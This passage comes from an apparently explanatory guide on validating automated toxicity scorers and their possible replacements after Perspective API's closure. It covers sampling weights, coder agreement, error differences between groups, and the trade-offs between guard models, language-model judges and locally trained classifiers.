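In the split sample, each flagged reply represents about 20 replies in the collection and each unflagged one about 134. Ignoring those weights raises recall to a spurious 96%, because the sample underrepresents the toxic replies that the scorer missed. Even with weights, finding four times as many toxic replies improves only the estimate of precision, because the estimate of recall depends on the misses and each sample contains only 15 to 20 of them. Extra labels improve the recall estimate more if they go to replies scoring just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common.

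### Report how far the coders agree

At least two coders should label each reply independently, and the researcher should report their kappa from before they settled any differences. The researcher should calculate it on the random part of the sample, or apply the sampling weights, because kappa from a sample enriched with toxic posts doesn't apply to the whole collection. If the study is about how women councillors experience the replies, some of the coders should have that experience.

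Agreement still doesn't prove validity. *How we do things with words* (2019) argues that where nobody has an objective answer to compare with, accuracy is a better indication of reliability than of validity. Pita describes a speed-dating study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts how attracted people were to each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts. Coders could likewise agree because they share a mistaken idea of what upsets councillors, and asking some councillors would reveal the mistake.

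### Test for errors that differ between groups, languages and periods

The researcher next estimates recall and the false-positive rate separately for replies to women and to men. If half of the 2,000 random replies are to women and half are to men, each group contains about 50 toxic replies. The margin of error on the difference in recall between the groups is then 16 percentage points. For the difference in false-positive rates it is only 1.3 points, because each group contains many more harmless replies.

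When only 5% of replies are toxic, a small difference in false-positive rates can distort a comparison more than a large difference in recall. An undetected difference of 1.3 points in false-positive rates would create a false gap of about 1.2 points in measured toxicity, since it applies to the 95% of replies that are harmless. A 16-point difference in recall would create a false gap of only 0.8 points, since it applies to the other 5%. Either gap could be mistaken for a real difference in toxicity. So a researcher who finds no significant difference in error rates shouldn't assume that the raw scores are comparable.

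Comparisons across languages or years need labels from each language and year. Measuring them all the same way isn't always fairest. Adcock and Collier describe studies that measured the same concept with different indicators in different countries, or adjusted a shared indicator for local conditions. Lind and colleagues give the example of "grünlinksversifft" (roughly "green-left-filthy"), a German political insult with no direct American equivalent. A German codebook should include it even though an English one would have no matching entry.

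### Fix the threshold, correct the estimate and publish the record

If the study needs a threshold, the researcher should choose it on a pilot sample and record it in a written plan before comparing women with men. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted, perhaps unconsciously, to keep the threshold that gives the clearest result. The plan should also name the attribute to score, the rule for handling long texts and the other thresholds to report.

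Researchers can then use the labelled sample to correct the comparison, with the difference estimator or a regression method built on the same idea. With 1,000 random labels per gender, the margin of error on the corrected difference is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 from the human labels alone. The study could therefore detect a difference between rates of 5% and 7%, but not between 5% and 6%. It is better to calculate this margin before paying the coders.

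Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers who archive Perspective scores to record the query date, the threshold and, if available, the version. For language models used as judges, they also ask for the settings and system prompts. To let others redo the correction, a researcher should add the codebook, every coder's individual labels and each post's probability of selection. If privacy or platform rules prevent publishing the posts, the researcher can release their identifiers with the scores and labels.

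### What researchers usually do

Few studies validate their measures this thoroughly. Lind and colleagues cite a review by Stecker and others (2024) in which only 54% of articles using computational text analysis in leading communication journals reported any validation. The framework by Lind and colleagues draws on 854 text-analysis studies published between January 2016 and September 2020 in major journals of communication, political science, sociology and psychology. About 45% of these studies justified the comparability of their samples, 30% compared their output with another measure, and 10% validated their modelling choices.

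Published papers also rarely say what kind of evidence their validation steps provide. In an earlier review, Birkenmaier and colleagues found such a statement for only 9% of the steps. A reader who sees "we validated the measure" therefore often can't tell whether someone read a few examples or tested the scorer on a random sample.

The review closest to toxicity research covers 115 studies that measured racism and related concepts in text. *Measuring racism and related concepts using computational text-as-data approaches* (2025), a summary from the German internet research centre CAIS, describes a wide range of concepts, heavy reliance on Twitter and a strong preference for supervised classifiers. *Tracing Racism in Text Data*, a poster by Kathirgamalingam, one of the reviewers, reports that researchers used different concepts interchangeably, engaged little with theory, relied on a few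 existing datasets and rarely validated how they had collected their data. The review covers articles from 2004 to 2023, so it can't show whether practice has improved since researchers took up large language models.

Most of these figures describe text analysis in general, and ready-made scorers may have had more or less scrutiny than other methods. Perspective's closure hasn't ended demand for measures built on it. *Profiling Digital Hate* (2026), which combines several Perspective attributes, appeared less than six months before the API's last day.

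### Ten requirements for a successor

Researchers can check the scores in their own study, but they can't stop a company from changing or closing the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues therefore set out ten requirements for shared measurement tools, five technical (T) and five on governance (G).

| Requirement | What a successor should do |
| --- | --- |
| T1 Reproducibility | Give every model, dataset and metric a fixed version that researchers can cite |
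| T2 Validity | State the construct, the conditions for using it and where it stops applying |
| T3 Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and earlier messages, or report that they are missing |
| T4 Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| T5 Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| G1 Independence | Be open source, free of any vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
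| G2 Transparency | Open the model, training data and raters' instructions to outside audit |
| G3 Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and keep a record of their disagreements |
| G4 Accountability | Undergo continuous independent audits and publish the findings and fixes |
| G5 Sustainability | Spread funding so that no single funder's exit can end it |

Some of this already exists in projects that don't measure toxicity. EleutherAI, a research group, runs an open framework for testing language models in which every task has a version number that goes up after any change that makes new results no longer comparable with old ones. Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, whereas Jigsaw is closing Perspective.

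The requirements can also conflict with privacy. Scoring a message with its author, target and history requires holding more personal data, and publishing raters' backgrounds could expose people in small communities. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not estimate what their proposal would cost.

They wrote a position paper and did not test any successor against the ten requirements. They also warn that Perspective's closed rivals have no comparable public record, so having fewer known faults doesn't mean those rivals are better.

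The ten requirements concern infrastructure, so meeting them doesn't show whether a particular finding is sound. A tool could meet all of them and still measure the wrong construct for a study of councillors.

### Choosing a replacement

The table compares the main options on four of the requirements. Hartmann and colleagues assessed Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation endpoint (its free online scoring service) and guard models. The table extends the same questions to general language models and locally trained classifiers.

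| Option | Fixed version (T1) | Construct (T2) | Context (T3) | Open to audit (G2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | Yes, if researchers keep the model file | Jigsaw's toxicity | No | Mostly |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No | Thirteen fixed categories | No separate field for it | No |
| Open guard models | Yes, if researchers keep the model and the prompt | The researcher's written policy | Possible | Partly |
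| General language models | Only if researchers can download the model | The researcher's prompt | Possible | Rarely |
| Classifier trained on the study's labels | Yes | The study's own codebook | If coders and model both get it | Yes |

None of these options meets the requirement on uncertainty automatically, and each language needs its own test.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, check text against a written policy, so a researcher can supply the study's definition instead of accepting Jigsaw's. Hartmann and colleagues count this as progress on context, although a policy doesn't identify who is speaking or to whom. They object that prompts are no better versioned than models were. Researchers can easily fix this for a single study by publishing the prompt, but studies with different prompts remain hard to compare.

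Developers were still releasing new guard models in late 2026. On 6 October, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) announced PolicyLM-1.7B in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. This small open model takes a policy as input and returns scores from 0 to 1 for several categories at once. It is similar in form to Perspective, which users are losing, but it is intended for moderation teams, so social scientists should validate it like any other scorer. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, with a model card covering training data, demographic performance and known limitations. The classifier cannot score text, but text scorers should come with similar documentation.

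General language models can apply a written definition too. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) used Phi-4, an open model, to label 20 million messages from the live-streaming platform. The model received Twitch's own categories of harmful messages and the ten seconds of chat before each message. It labelled 2.4% of messages toxic, with rates ranging from 2% in streams of sports games to 3.2% in streams of online battle games. Its agreement with three human raters (average kappa 0.53) was close to their agreement with one another (0.55).

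That is encouraging, but the test used only 100 messages, half toxic and half not. If the model's labels defined the halves, a kappa of 0.53 means the model and a typical rater disagreed on 23 or 24 messages. If just five of those were toxic messages the model had missed, 10% of all unflagged messages would be toxic, and there would be four times as many missed toxic messages as flagged messages. The sample is far too small to support a comparison between 2% and 3.2%.

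A larger model can still miss many toxic conversations. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tested a model with 120 billion parameters on 898 conversations between software developers. It labelled all 696 harmless conversations correctly but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. If a model has no false positives and misses half of the toxic conversations in every project, it halves all the rates but leaves the ratios between projects unchanged. Researchers could then still use it to compare projects, but they would have to show that it misses the same share in each one.

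Pita's examples are more worrying because the errors varied with the group being studied. Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes written by sociologists. For ten codes, the errors depended on who the interviewee was, and on some questions they were large enough to reverse the result. A classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had biased errors on only one code and recovered the true relationships.

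Prompt wording is another risk because it can change the results. In a study of moral language that Pita cites, a model found appeals to authority 96% more often than human coders did, but 38% less often after worked examples were added to the prompt. However, Haiku still treated "you" as toxic after most changes to its instructions.

A classifier trained on local labels is the most likely to measure the study's construct, and Buzelin and colleagues needed only 100 labelled tweets to beat Perspective in Portuguese. But somebody has to train it, it will reproduce the coders' mistakes, and it probably won't transfer to another platform. Training and testing also need separate labels. If 5% of posts are toxic, a random sample of 2,000 might contain 100 toxic examples, which leaves 50 for each when split evenly.

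For most studies in one language, it makes sense to try both a local classifier and an open model with the study's definition, then keep whichever does better on held-out labels. Hartmann and colleagues likewise advise new projects to use open models with clear versions. However, the choice of scorer matters less than the random sample.

### When lighter checks are enough

A researcher who only wants to find interesting material does not need validation on this scale. With the scorer in the councillor example, a coder could find 100 toxic replies by reading about 150 flagged ones instead of 2,000 random ones, and could easily check precision while reading. Ranking threads by score to decide which to read first requires even less validation, since a bad ranking only wastes time.

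A scorer can also reduce the amount of labelling by hand in a large study. Rahman and colleagues used a small model to label more than 124,000 conversations from GitHub, a site where developers work together on software. A second program picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people reviewed about 1.5% of the collection. On the 898 test conversations, this program sent 80 for review and caught 69% of the small model's errors. Reviewing the conversations where another language model disagreed with the small model caught only 5%, so researchers who use two models to check each other may miss most errors.

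Reviewing suspicious cases improves their labels but can't show how many errors remain among the rest. To report how common toxicity is, the researcher also needs labels for a random sample of the unreviewed conversations.

Lighter checks are not enough when the scores determine what readers learn about the world. Publishing a ranking of the 20 most abused councillors invites readers to compare them, and the scorer could distort that comparison if it makes more errors for some councillors than for others. An account of "what abuse of councillors looks like" based only on flagged replies would overrepresent swearing and leave out much of the sarcasm. A failure to find something is even weaker evidence. If the scorer flags no threats against a councillor, there may have been none, or it may have missed threats in polite language, such as a message giving her address and the time she gets home.
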